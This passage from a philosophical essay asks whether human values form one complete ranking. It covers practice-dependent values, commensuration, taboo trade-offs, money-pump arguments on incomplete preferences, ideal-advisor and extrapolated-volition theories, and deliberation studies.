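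A change in circumstances can be even harder to separate from a change in values. A man who rates family life higher at thirty-five than at twenty may have learned what having children is like, or becoming a father may have changed what he cares about. Stigler and Becker would say that his tastes had not changed, but experience had made family life more rewarding for him. Their approach less easily explains why the children of immigrants judge women's work differently from neighbours who face the same wages and laws, unless upbringing left them with different skills and costs.

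Even families whose ancestors used the plough may have passed on a belief instead of a value. One question in the General Social Survey is whether a working mother can have as warm and secure a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, which is mostly a question of fact. Whether men have more right to scarce jobs is mostly a question of value. Researchers could ask both questions of people with and without ancestors who used the plough. If the two groups agreed about working mothers but still disagreed about the right to jobs, the belief about mothers could not explain the difference, and it would be more likely that the families had passed on different values.

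## Do social practices create values or only pass them on?

If immigrant families still hold their ancestors' views about women's work, they have passed those views down, which is different from creating them. A child learns from other people that 7 × 8 is 56, but that doesn't mean her teachers made it true. She may also learn from other people that a good opera fits its music to its words, but it is less clear that there was anything to know about good opera before people began composing and attending operas.

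### How a practice could create a standard

Raz says that people sustain a value when they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe it is worthwhile to behave that way. They need not understand the value. The Florentines who staged the first operas around 1600 thought they were reviving the ancient Greek way of performing tragedy. By Raz's definition, they could still have been sustaining the excellence of opera, even though they had not yet recognised it.

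In his main argument, Raz says that a person can't understand what an opera is without some idea of what a good one is like, for instance that the words and music enrich each other. If such standards partly define the art form, and the art form began at a particular time, it is natural to think that the standards began then too. Raz says the same of states and close friendships. He adds that practices create bad things as well as good ones, since those that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible.

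A critic could reply that, even before opera existed, it was true that any drama set to music would be better if the drama and the music enriched each other. Raz could answer that a value exists only if something could have it, and that nobody in 1300 could have composed a good opera. This part of the dispute may be about the meaning of "exist". Both sides can agree that an observer who knew everything about the people alive in 1300 would have found no sign that anyone valued opera.

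The critic's reply works less well for specific standards. Raz points out that a good romantic comedy has to combine optimism, generosity and good plotting in a special way. Similarly, features that make a Byzantine church good might spoil a Gothic one. He thinks we judge each church by the standards of its own kind, and may then call both good without qualification, even if neither is better than the other. An observer who pooled people's judgements of the two kinds and looked for one set of weights on light, height and ornament would find apparent contradictions because the judgements follow two standards. As with Chang's covering values, the observer could avoid this by recording which standard each judgement used.

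Raz makes a weaker claim about values that can exist without a practice, such as freedom. People can be free without anyone realising it. But the point of freedom is to let people pursue worthwhile things, and practices create many of these, including marriage, music and most careers.

### Korsgaard, Pippin and Williams

Three philosophers replied in the book that published Raz's lectures. Korsgaard (2003), in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, draws on Immanuel Kant's view that the power to set ends distinguishes humanity, and concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. If a castaway invents a game with pebbles and works hard to get better at it, a Kantian can say that the game matters because she has made it her end. Raz must either count one person's habits as a practice or say that excellence at the game does not exist until other people take it up. But a Kantian has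 to explain why some ends, such as counting blades of grass all day, seem hardly worth setting. Raz agrees that values have no point without people or other beings who can appreciate them, so he and Korsgaard disagree mainly about what else values need.

Robert Pippin replied to Raz in *The Conditions of Value*, and Stanford Humanities Center's *The Problem of Value Pluralism in Aesthetic Politics* revisits their exchange as a debate about value pluralism. In his work on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, Pippin says that norms bind people because people hold one another to them, and that norms lose this authority when a way of life no longer supports them. This makes it harder to accept Raz's view that values outlive their practices. People can still read and admire Greek tragedies, but nobody can now win honour by shooting a rival in a duel, however much historians know about the rules. Raz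 could reply that this kind of honour was never worth having, or that it still exists but is out of reach.

In *Relativism, History, and the Existence of Values*, Bernard Williams largely agreed with Pippin. He had already argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that judging another society's outlook as right or wrong has little point unless we could adopt it. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Raz, by contrast, thinks that once a value exists, it "bears on everything, without restriction". He could therefore criticise a pharaoh's courts for ignoring the rule of law, even if that value emerged thousands of years later. In his response to the three replies, Raz described the lectures as an early attempt at the subject and returned to how social dependence differs from relativism.

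### Chess, chastity and honour

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a simpler example of a good that needs a practice. An adult offers a child sweets for playing chess, and more sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. In time she may enjoy the particular kind of analysis, imagination and competition that chess requires, and if she cheats then, she defeats herself. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to the practice, because people can identify them only by playing chess or a similar game. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which she could get in other ways.

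The words "or a similar game" matter because strategic imagination could exist without chess, whereas a brilliant queen sacrifice could not exist without the rules that give the queen its power. Raz likewise says that the more specific values are, the more plausible it seems that they depend on practices.

Thick concepts such as chastity and treachery connect practices with the words people use to make judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that such a concept could be divided into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. Williams doubted this. Someone who did not see why people object to treachery might memorise a hundred examples and still be unable to say whether a new case counted. But Williams also thought that a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, could learn to use a community's concepts correctly without sharing its values. If so, an observer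 may still be able to learn values that depend on a practice, but would need more than a list of choices. Raz makes a related point about a good judge of wine, who can explain any of her decisions but cannot write down a full procedure for making them. People pass on this kind of knowledge largely through personal contact.

A community can use a thick concept to praise something for centuries even if that thing isn't good. An essay in Aeon describes disputes about sexual morality as partly about whether people should think in terms of chastity or liberation. People who give up the word "chaste" usually accept that some people abstain from sex but deny that abstaining is a virtue.

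In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, such as loving, respecting, honouring or using them, and that they can do so only where shared norms uphold those ways of valuing. If a dinner guest hands his host £30 as a sign of affection, in many places it will still be a payment, and probably an insult, because he cannot change by himself what paying for dinner expresses. Anderson's claim is about how people can value things, so it could be true even if Raz is wrong about which values exist. It also does not by itself rule out a single ranking, since a woman who loves her brother and merely uses her car may still know which she would save from a fire.

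### From "learned" to "made"

Learning a value from other people does not show that they created it. That conclusion also requires that nothing could have the value without the social practice that passes it on. We can test this by imagining that the practice never existed. If nobody had ever played chess, there would be no brilliant queen sacrifices, but relief from pain would still be good.

Friendship is harder to classify. Raz thinks even the feelings and actions that belong to close friendship are socially determined. A critic can point to values that people seem to share everywhere. Anthropologists recorded approval of helping relatives and returning favours across sixty societies, for example. This is evidence that these values don't depend on any one society's practices, but they may still depend on social practices, because every society may have some that sustain them.

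Dismissing a value merely because of where it came from is also a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Raz avoids it by separating the explanation of how a value arose from the explanation of why it is worth having. A historian can explain why opera began when it did, while a critic explains why operatic excellence is worth having by describing what words and music achieve together. Similarly, custom helps to make lilies a suitable birthday present, but other people's opinions don't make lilies beautiful. Some political philosophers give practices a larger role. According to *‘Recover it from the facts as we know them’*, Andrea Sangiovanni's version of "practice-dependence" holds that practices help determine the content, scope and justification of a conception of a value.

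The origin of a value can still be relevant evidence. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), Williams calls a history "vindicatory" if it shows that a new outlook solved problems that supporters of the old one could recognise. He thought the history of science is often vindicatory, but the history of liberal ideas' victory over older hierarchies is not, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as an improvement. An origin may also show that the reason for a value no longer holds. If people first came to regard the home as women's place because ploughing took upper-body strength, that reason does not apply to office work.

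Forrester believes there is a complete ranking that nobody can see. Raz rejects this idea for cultural values. Whether such a ranking could exist depends partly on whether practices create values. If a practice created the standard for good clarinet playing and left part of it open, there is no fact about the open part for anyone to be ignorant of. If practices only pass on standards that exist anyway, a hidden ranking remains possible.

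### Putting different things on one measure

Practices can also create comparisons. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens describe commensuration as the work people and institutions do to turn different qualities into amounts of one thing. A university that averages grades can rank a student who is excellent at music and poor at physics against one who is fairly good at both. Market prices let people compare a painting with a tractor. In each case someone has decided what to count and what to leave out.

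Health economists use a score called the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Suppose people say that ten years with a painful hip are as good as seven healthy years. A year with a painful hip then counts as 0.7 QALYs. If an operation raises this to 0.9 for fifteen years, it produces 0.2 × 15 = 3 QALYs. A cancer drug that gives someone two more years at 0.8 produces 1.6. The score lets a health service rank the operation above the drug, which it could not do when one result was "less pain" and the other was "more time". The ranking depends on both the arithmetic and the decision that enough years of a small improvement can outweigh two extra years of life.

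People may reject such a ranking. In 1990 Oregon ranked treatments for its public health insurance by benefit per dollar. David Hadorn (1991) reports in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* that some dental caps ranked above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. Because caps are cheap, many patients could have one for the price of a single operation. Officials abandoned the method after objections. One explanation is that the scores were inaccurate, which better data could correct. Another is that many people do not think any number of dental caps can outweigh a life.

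In the earlier example of a chooser who could narrow her weight on creativity only to between 0.4 and 0.6, an adviser who fixed it at 0.5 would have commensurated the two careers. He would have given her a way to decide, but not discovered that the careers were equally good. An institution that fixes weights for thousands of people does something similar, and its scores can then change what they measure. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to published rankings (discussed in Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*). Some schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, because those scores raised a school's rank.

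### Trades that people refuse

Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* that refusing certain comparisons is part of some relationships. A person may leave her husband for a month to take an interesting job, but she would probably be indignant if a stranger offered her money just to stay away from him. Raz thinks that only people who regard friendship and money as incomparable can have friends. If he is right, this incomparability depends on a social practice, because the norms of friendship include refusing to put a price on it.

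Chang replies that a good friend thinks friendship is much better than money. This explains the friend's indignation at least as well, and it also explains why selling a friend for a dollar would be a terrible choice rather than a choice between two unranked options. Raz can answer that someone who kept a friend only because no offer had been high enough would not be much of a friend. But that may only mean that friends should avoid certain thoughts, and it does not show that friendship and money cannot be ranked.

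Experiments confirm that people object to considering certain trades as well as to making them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a large sum to save a boy's life and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock and colleagues call the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money. The second kind sets two sacred values against each other.

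In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges and colleagues presented Israeli settlers and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding a material benefit to a deal increased anger and support for violence among participants who regarded the issue as sacred. These participants were less opposed when the deal included a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred.

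Refusals like these might be a bargaining tactic, since someone who says land has no price may be waiting for a better offer. In Ginges's experiment, however, better material offers made people more hostile, which we would not expect if they were simply bargaining. Bargaining also cannot explain why people condemned a fictional administrator, who had nothing to offer them. They may instead have been displaying loyalty to a norm against the trade. That would still be evidence that the norm is shared, because such a display works only if other people care about the norm, but it would be much weaker evidence that the people making the display could not rank the options.

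Some refusals to compromise a value are less absolute than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who said they would never trade a value often allowed exceptions when the harm to it was small or unlikely. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012), in *The Price of Your Soul*, offered participants real money to sign statements that contradicted their values. Participants turned the money down for some of their values, but the most they could receive was $100, so they might have accepted a larger sum.

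A settler who sincerely refuses to sell land at any price may still have a complete ranking: keeping the land first, exchanging it for recognition second and selling it for money last. The results of Ginges and colleagues do, however, count against a score that values the land and the money separately and adds them up. Under such a score, more money would always make a deal better, but for these participants, accepting money changed what giving up the land would mean.

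### When a score replaces a value

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different effect of commensuration, which he calls "value capture". People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simpler, usually numerical version of those values, and they let that version dominate their reasoning. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to be healthier and end up caring about her step count, or go to university out of curiosity and end up caring about grades. Nguyen also uses Espeland and Sauder's research on law schools. Applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education before the rankings existed, but afterwards many aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

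Nguyen objects that institutions design metrics to be easy to collect and to mean the same thing everywhere, so they cannot suit each person's circumstances. A person who adopts one as her own value loses the chance to adjust her values as she learns what suits her. One could reply that people have always taken values from their surroundings, and that a beginner may need a simple goal before she can appreciate a subtle one, as the child needed sweets before she could enjoy chess. But the child starts with an external reward and comes to value the game itself, whereas the student's curiosity gives way to the pursuit of an external mark.

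Value capture also makes it harder to tell whether people have a single scale. An applicant who always prefers the higher-ranked school will make complete, consistent and stable choices, and a model fitted to them will predict her next choice well. But the order may come from a magazine's formula. Researchers could check by giving all applicants the same facts about each school and hiding the rankings from some. If those applicants left more pairs of schools unranked, or weighed the facts in more varied ways, the rankings would have supplied some of the order in the other applicants' choices.

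## Would rationality or full reflection produce one complete ranking?

Someone can accept that people's present values have gaps, shift with the wording of a question and take some of their order from published rankings, and still believe that those values, once corrected, would form one complete ranking. On this view, the gaps are mistakes or unfinished thinking. A person would not have them if she were fully rational, or if she knew enough and reflected for long enough, and observers should try to learn the values she would have then. Defenders of this view have to show that rationality forbids gaps or that reflection would close them.

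### Losing money through acceptable trades

The best-known argument that rationality forbids gaps is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person making them but together leave her worse off by her own standards than if she had made none. Chang described a version for gaps in 1997. Suppose the person choosing between music and law has an offer from an orchestra with a £100 signing bonus. She has a preferential gap between the two careers, and £100 is too little to close it.

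1. A trader offers her a job at a law firm in exchange for the orchestra job. She doesn't prefer music with the bonus to law, so she has no preference against the exchange, and she accepts.
2. He then offers her the orchestra job again, without the bonus. She doesn't prefer law to that either, so she accepts.

She now has the job she started with and £100 less, although she knew about both offers in advance. If she had regarded law and the orchestra job without the bonus as exactly equal, she would have refused the first exchange.

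In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that people whose choices don't fit a utility function give up things they want and get nothing in return. In his example, a hospital spends £1 million to save a life on one ward but refuses to spend £100,000 to save a life on another. By moving the money, it could save as many lives and have £900,000 left. To rule out this waste, it must choose as if saving a life were worth the same amount on every ward.

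The hospital example is more persuasive than the job example because the waste occurs without anyone setting a trap. But the hospital only needs to use the same price throughout its budget, and either £200,000 or £300,000 would avoid the waste, so the argument doesn't show that a life is worth either amount. Avoiding waste doesn't even require a fixed weight on each value. In the earlier example, the chooser could take up teaching music without waste, although no fixed weight would recommend it.

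The job example also has a weakness, which Johan Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The chooser does not have to accept the second exchange, and if she keeps the law job, the trader has not exploited her. Gustafsson still thinks she should refuse the first exchange. He argues that ending up with the orchestra job minus the bonus is irrational, so at least one of her choices must have been irrational. The second was not, because by then she could no longer keep the bonus and she didn't prefer the law job, so the first must have been. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person later happens to do, so the first exchange is irrational even if she refuses the second. Gustafsson concludes that people should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave them with something worse and could not leave them with anything they prefer to the original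 option.

This precaution protects the chooser from the two exchanges, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes her to a longer series of offers. Suppose she holds an orchestra job with a £200 bonus and can keep it by refusing four offers, which she knows about in advance. Accepting any offer ends the series. The bonuses are again too small to give her a preference between music and law. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

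| Offer | What she would do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: law, no bonus | Accept or refuse | She has a gap between this and music with £200 |
| Third: law with £100 | Accept | Refusing might leave her with law and no bonus, and could not get her anything she prefers |
| Second: music, no bonus | Accept or refuse | Refusing would get her law with £100, and she prefers neither |
| First: music with £100 | Accept | Refusing might leave her with music and no bonus, and could not get her anything she prefers |

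She therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with a £100 bonus when she could have kept £200. If Gustafsson is right about precaution, rationality this time requires her to accept the loss. He concludes that rationality must rule out the gap that caused it.

### Refusing to go below what one has turned down

One of the ten premises in Gustafsson's argument is that only the options a person can still reach affect what it is rational for her to choose. Elliott Thornley (2023) rejects this kind of restriction in *There are no coherence theorems*. He suggests that a person with gaps can follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. In the job example, once the chooser has turned down music with the bonus, the rule stops her from taking music without it, so she keeps the law job.

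The rule also protects her in the longer series. If she refuses law with £100, she can't later take law with no bonus, so she will keep music with £200. If she refuses music with £100, she can't later take music with no bonus. Refusing the first offer, music with £100, can therefore lead only to music with £200 or law with £100. She prefers music with £200 to the first offer and does not rank law with £100 below it, so precaution now favours refusing.

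Thornley argues that the rule never makes a person act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one. A conflict would arise if she had turned down music with the bonus and the only jobs left were music without it, which the rule forbids, and one she likes even less. But she likes both of those jobs less than music with the bonus, so she would have foreseen this choice and kept the job with the bonus.

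Sami Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. In his version, a person considers whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another acceptable plan, and may follow any of the rest. She never has to accept a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even when she is uncertain about outcomes. Given the four offers, she would follow a plan that ends in music with £200 or law with £100.

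The economist Michael Mandler defended incomplete preferences in earlier work, including *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he argues that people can protect themselves by keeping what they have unless someone offers them something clearly better. The chooser would then refuse to trade her orchestra job for one in law. This habit would also explain the endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Toby Handfield also defends keeping the status quo as a reasonable heuristic in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*.

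However, keeping what one has can mean missing a gain. Suppose the chooser holds the orchestra job without a bonus, and could exchange it for law, then law for the orchestra job with a £100 bonus. She refuses the first exchange because law is not clearly better, so she never gets the bonus. In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell use cases like this to argue that anyone who avoids such losses must maximise a utility function. Thornley replies that they consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Petersen's rule excludes the plan of keeping the job without the bonus, because another plan gets her the same job with it.

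These better rules also have a drawback, because they make past choices matter in a way that Gustafsson finds hard to justify. Suppose two women with the same preferences can each take a law job or an orchestra job without a bonus, but one of them has already turned down the orchestra job with a bonus. Thornley's rule forbids only the woman who turned down the bonus to take the orchestra job without one. Gustafsson objects that the bonus is now a sunk cost. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan unless they preferred to depart from it, but he thinks people can rationally depart from a plan when they have no preference either way.

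A defender of the rule can reply that the chooser's preferences do not settle the choice, so she gives up nothing she prefers by letting her past choices settle it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a similar idea by separating how people evaluate options from how they act when that evaluation is incomplete. A person with no exact price in mind for a keyboard might pick one arbitrarily and then keep her other prices consistent with it. On this account, consistent prices and a reluctance to abandon sunk costs can both come from sensible ways of handling incomplete preferences.

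Thornley's rule also needs an exception for losses that the chooser could not foresee. Suppose she gives up the orchestra job with the bonus for law, and the law firm unexpectedly closes. Her only options are now the orchestra job without the bonus and unemployment. Without the exception, the rule would forbid both, because she likes both less than the job she turned down. Thornley would say that such losses reflect her lack of knowledge and not a defect in her preferences.

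A commenter on Petersen's article raises a different objection, that once someone picks a plan, she behaves as if she had a complete ranking that favoured it. Petersen replies that choosing law on one occasion does not mean she prefers it, because she might choose music if she faced the same decision again. He also proves that repeated choices do not fill in her ranking if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much of the ranking her choices can fill in. But if an observer sees only one career, a complete ranking may fit it perfectly, even though the person could equally have followed another plan.

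Even if Gustafsson is right that a rational person ought to have a complete ranking, the money pump does not show that she already has a particular one for the observer to recover. He says she need only be disposed to rank two options when she compares them, just as a calculator can work out any sum someone enters without storing every sum. In the example of music and law, a fixed weight on creativity of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 would protect her from the pump.

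### Convergence, agreement and completeness

Reflection might give a person a reason to choose one weight for a value over another. To fully support the view that one complete ranking can be recovered from human values, reflection would have to do three things. It would have to lead each person to the same values whatever she read, experienced or considered first. It would have to lead different people to the same values as each other. It would also have to close every gap in their rankings.

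Each effect can occur without the others. Suppose the chooser concludes that the weight on creativity lies between 0.4 and 0.6, whichever route her reflection takes. Her reflection has converged, but her ranking still has a gap between music and law. If everyone else reached the same conclusion, they would agree and all have the same gap. Or suppose she settles on 0.45 if she reads a defence of public service first, and on 0.55 if she starts with a musician's memoir. Her ranking is complete either way, but law comes first on one route and music on the other.

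### Advice from a better-informed self

Ideal-advisor theories say that what is good for a person, or what is valuable, depends on what people would want under better conditions. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton holds that Lonnie's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want him to want in his actual situation, which is clear fluids.

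David Lewis says in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. By "valuing" something, he means wanting to want it. An addict may want a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he did not want it. Lewis allows that people might value different things even after imagining the same things this fully.

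Both theories work well when someone is mistaken about a fact, as Lonnie is. The choice between music and law is harder because the advisor may also have to know what each life is like for the person living it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that nobody could know all this at once. Part of what a life is like may depend on not knowing the alternatives. For example, someone who has lived in ten cities cannot experience a village the way someone who has never left it does.

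Sobel considers letting the advisor live each life in turn, with her memory of the others erased, and then restoring all her memories. But she would have to compare these memories from some point of view. If she ended as a lawyer, she might remember the musician's joys without still caring about them as the musician did. The order in which she lived the lives might also affect how she remembered them.

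In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati adds that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A cautious person may know every fact about mountaineering and still not see its appeal, while a daring one may not see the appeal of a quiet routine. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be very different from either of them, so it is unclear why the cautious person should accept her verdict on what is good for him.

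Railton can answer part of this objection, because his advisor considers what the actual person should want rather than what she would want for herself. An advisor who had come to love mountains could still recommend a quiet life to a cautious man. But she would need some way to balance his present character against the person he might become. A defender of ideal advisors could also require only that the advisor know enough to compare the few options someone faces. Such an advisor would often help the person make a better decision, but would not produce one ranking of everything that person might value.

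L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why a person may not be able to form the relevant view in advance. Some experiences teach people what they could not have known otherwise, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. Some also change what people care about, and having a first child may do both. A woman who now cares most about her work may come to care most about her child and be glad she had it, but she might be equally glad if she remained childless.

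She could ask parents what happened to them, or study surveys of people like her. She may learn how she would probably feel afterwards, but not whether she should decide by her present values or her later ones. Her later approval wouldn't show that the change was an improvement, because she would be judging it by the values it gave her. An advisor who had experienced parenthood would have the same difficulty.

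### When reflection can take different routes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends the idea of an informed self to all of humanity. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone helping Fred should give him box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these predictions converge and people's wishes cohere.

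Coherent extrapolated volition does not require every prediction to agree. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would come to want, and "muddle" for contradictions among those wants. He also wants preventing an action to require less agreement than bringing one about. Suppose an AI predicts ten ways that reflection could go for the person choosing between music and law. All ten rank both careers above idleness, but six put music first and four put law first. The AI would have good grounds to help her avoid idleness, but weak grounds to favour music. The proposal could therefore work to some extent even if people's values never formed a complete ranking. If the predictions diverged on most important questions, though, the proposal would offer little guidance about them.

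In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith argues that a person's reflection might lead her to different conclusions depending on how it went. For example, the order in which she met various arguments could affect which ones persuaded her, even if she had no false beliefs and made no logical mistakes. She could ask which way of reflecting she would endorse, but her answer might depend on how she reflected on that question. Carlsmith thinks people may eventually have to decide which version of themselves to trust, instead of expecting idealization to settle the question.

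Some experiments show that the order in which people consider moral dilemmas affects their judgements, even if they have long training in moral argument. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, a person could save five people by diverting a runaway vehicle towards one person. In another, he could save them only by pushing someone into its path. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as the non-philosophers'. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, so they seem to have fitted their principles to the judgements they had just made. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later found that asking philosophers to reflect carefully before answering did not remove such effects.

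These experiments show that a person can reason from cases to principles, as careful reflection often requires, and still reach conclusions that depend on the order in which she saw the cases. The experiments took only minutes, and years of reflection might correct this influence, so they do not show that full reflection would fail to converge. But someone who believes that longer reflection would remove these order effects needs evidence for it.

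### What people's rankings look like after discussion

Researchers can't observe full reflection, but they can observe what happens when people learn about a question and discuss it. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses such polls to study how people's rankings related to one another before and after discussion.

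They were interested in majority cycles, which can occur even when everyone has a complete ranking. Suppose a town must choose a low, medium or high budget for a park, and three groups of equal size rank the options as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Low | Medium | High |
| Parents | Medium | High | Low |
| Gardeners | High | Low | Medium |

The taxpayers and gardeners prefer the low budget to the medium one, the taxpayers and parents prefer the medium budget to the high one, and the parents and gardeners prefer the high budget to the low one. Whichever budget the town chooses, a majority prefers another, so the town has no best choice.

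The cycle disappears if the gardeners, who thought a half-finished park would be a waste of money, decide that a medium budget is better than a low one. They then rank the options high, medium, low. Everyone's ranking is now single-peaked along the line from low to high, meaning that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Medium beats both of the others by two groups to one. The groups keep their favourites and still disagree about the budget, but they now order the options along the same dimension. List and colleagues call this "meta-agreement".

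They measure how close a group is to this state by the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to one. (With three options and no ties, the share is always at least two-thirds, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the people, and putting that option in the middle of the line makes everyone else's ranking single-peaked.) In the polls, the share generally rose after discussion. It rose more on less prominent issues, which people had probably thought about less, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which options were best did not generally increase, so the rise was not just a side effect of growing agreement.

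Discussion seems to make people's rankings more alike in structure without making people want the same things. This helps with public choice, because a group can avoid cycles with less agreement than one might expect. But it gives little support to the view that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. It also provides almost no evidence on whether discussion closes gaps in a person's own ranking. To measure that, researchers would have to let participants leave options unranked before and after discussion.

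Discussion does not always make a group's preferences more coherent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulated groups whose members could be indifferent between options. Discussion usually brought the members' rankings closer to a structure that avoids cycles. But when members gave strong priority to their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles instead of removing them. Because these were simulations, they show what could happen, not how often it happens among real people.

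Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, call the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection "full-consideration" attitudes. They examine the worry that discussion may instead make people's attitudes more uniform or more extreme, or pull them towards the views of socially advantaged participants. Researchers can measure these changes, but it is harder to tell whether a change has moved people towards their full-consideration attitudes. For example, a group's attitudes may become more alike because everyone learned the same facts, or because quieter members gave way to a confident speaker.

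How a discussion is organised can also affect how well people reason. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 forums in which members of the public deliberated. Participants' reasoning improved significantly where the organisers combined group-building activities at the start with long deliberation. So anyone who defines people's true values as those they would hold after ideal deliberation has to say which arrangements are ideal, and people with different values may disagree about that too.

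## How should one choose for oneself and others if values are partial?

People often have to choose before they have finished judging, as Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. Someone who still cannot rank music and law after reflection may have to answer an orchestra's job offer by Friday. Sen distinguishes two standards that coincide for anyone with a complete ranking. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Suppose the chooser can take up music, law or a dull clerical job that is worse than both. Music and law are both maximal, but no option is optimal, because neither music nor law is at least as good as the other.

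If a person has finitely many options and her preferences do not run in a circle, at least one option is maximal, meaning that no other option is better. She can start with any option and keep moving to a better one for as long as there is one. She never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually reach a maximal one. Sen applies this to Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story that starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. Both haystacks were maximal and starving was worse than either, so the donkey did not need to compare the haystacks. In a later lecture, *Reason and Justice*, Sen rejects the belief that reasoning is unfinished until it has found a best option.

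Chang disagrees in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that only a positive relation between options can justify a choice. On her view, a person can rationally choose either music or law if the two are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. Sen could answer that both careers are still better than the clerical job, which is enough to justify taking one of them.

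Sen's rule may also allow too much. Teaching music, the third career in the earlier example, is maximal, so the rule permits it, even though either music or law ranks above it at every acceptable weight on creativity. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which excludes teaching because it permits only options that rank first on at least one acceptable weighting. Levi's rule is attractive if one weighting is correct and the chooser doesn't know which. If none is correct, it is harder to see what she does wrong by teaching, since no single alternative is better.

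### Picking, willing and committing

A shopper facing identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one over another. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call her selection "picking" and reserve "choosing" for selections based on a preference. The person torn between music and law could also pick, perhaps by tossing a coin. But the careers aren't interchangeable like the tins, so many people would find a coin toss inadequate.

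Raz holds that reasons determine which options are eligible, and the will then selects among them. Someone who chooses music over law for its beauty acts for a reason that doesn't apply to law, though it is not a reason to rank music above law. By contrast, a shopper's reason for taking one tin applies equally to every other tin. Raz thinks people express their character partly through which worthwhile things they pursue when reason permits several.

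Chang gives the will more power. She distinguishes reasons that people find from reasons that they create by committing themselves. Once the chooser commits herself to music, its beauty can count for more in her life than it would in someone else's. Her commitment cannot justify a bad option, because Chang thinks people can create reasons only when the reasons they find don't settle the choice. The new reason can't guide her commitment, since it doesn't exist until she commits herself. Chang can accept this difficulty because she claims that the chooser makes herself a musician rather than discovering that she already was one.

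These accounts differ over how the musician should respond if a law firm offers her a slightly better job a year later. If she merely picked music, she may pick law now. On Chang's view, she has a reason to refuse. Broome thinks that in choosing music over law, she also chose it over any worse legal career. But he thinks she may change her mind if she disowns her earlier decision, even if she ends up worse off than she might have been. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, suggest that gaps leave room for further standards, such as how well an option fits a person's previous choices.

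### A coin, two boxes and a dollar

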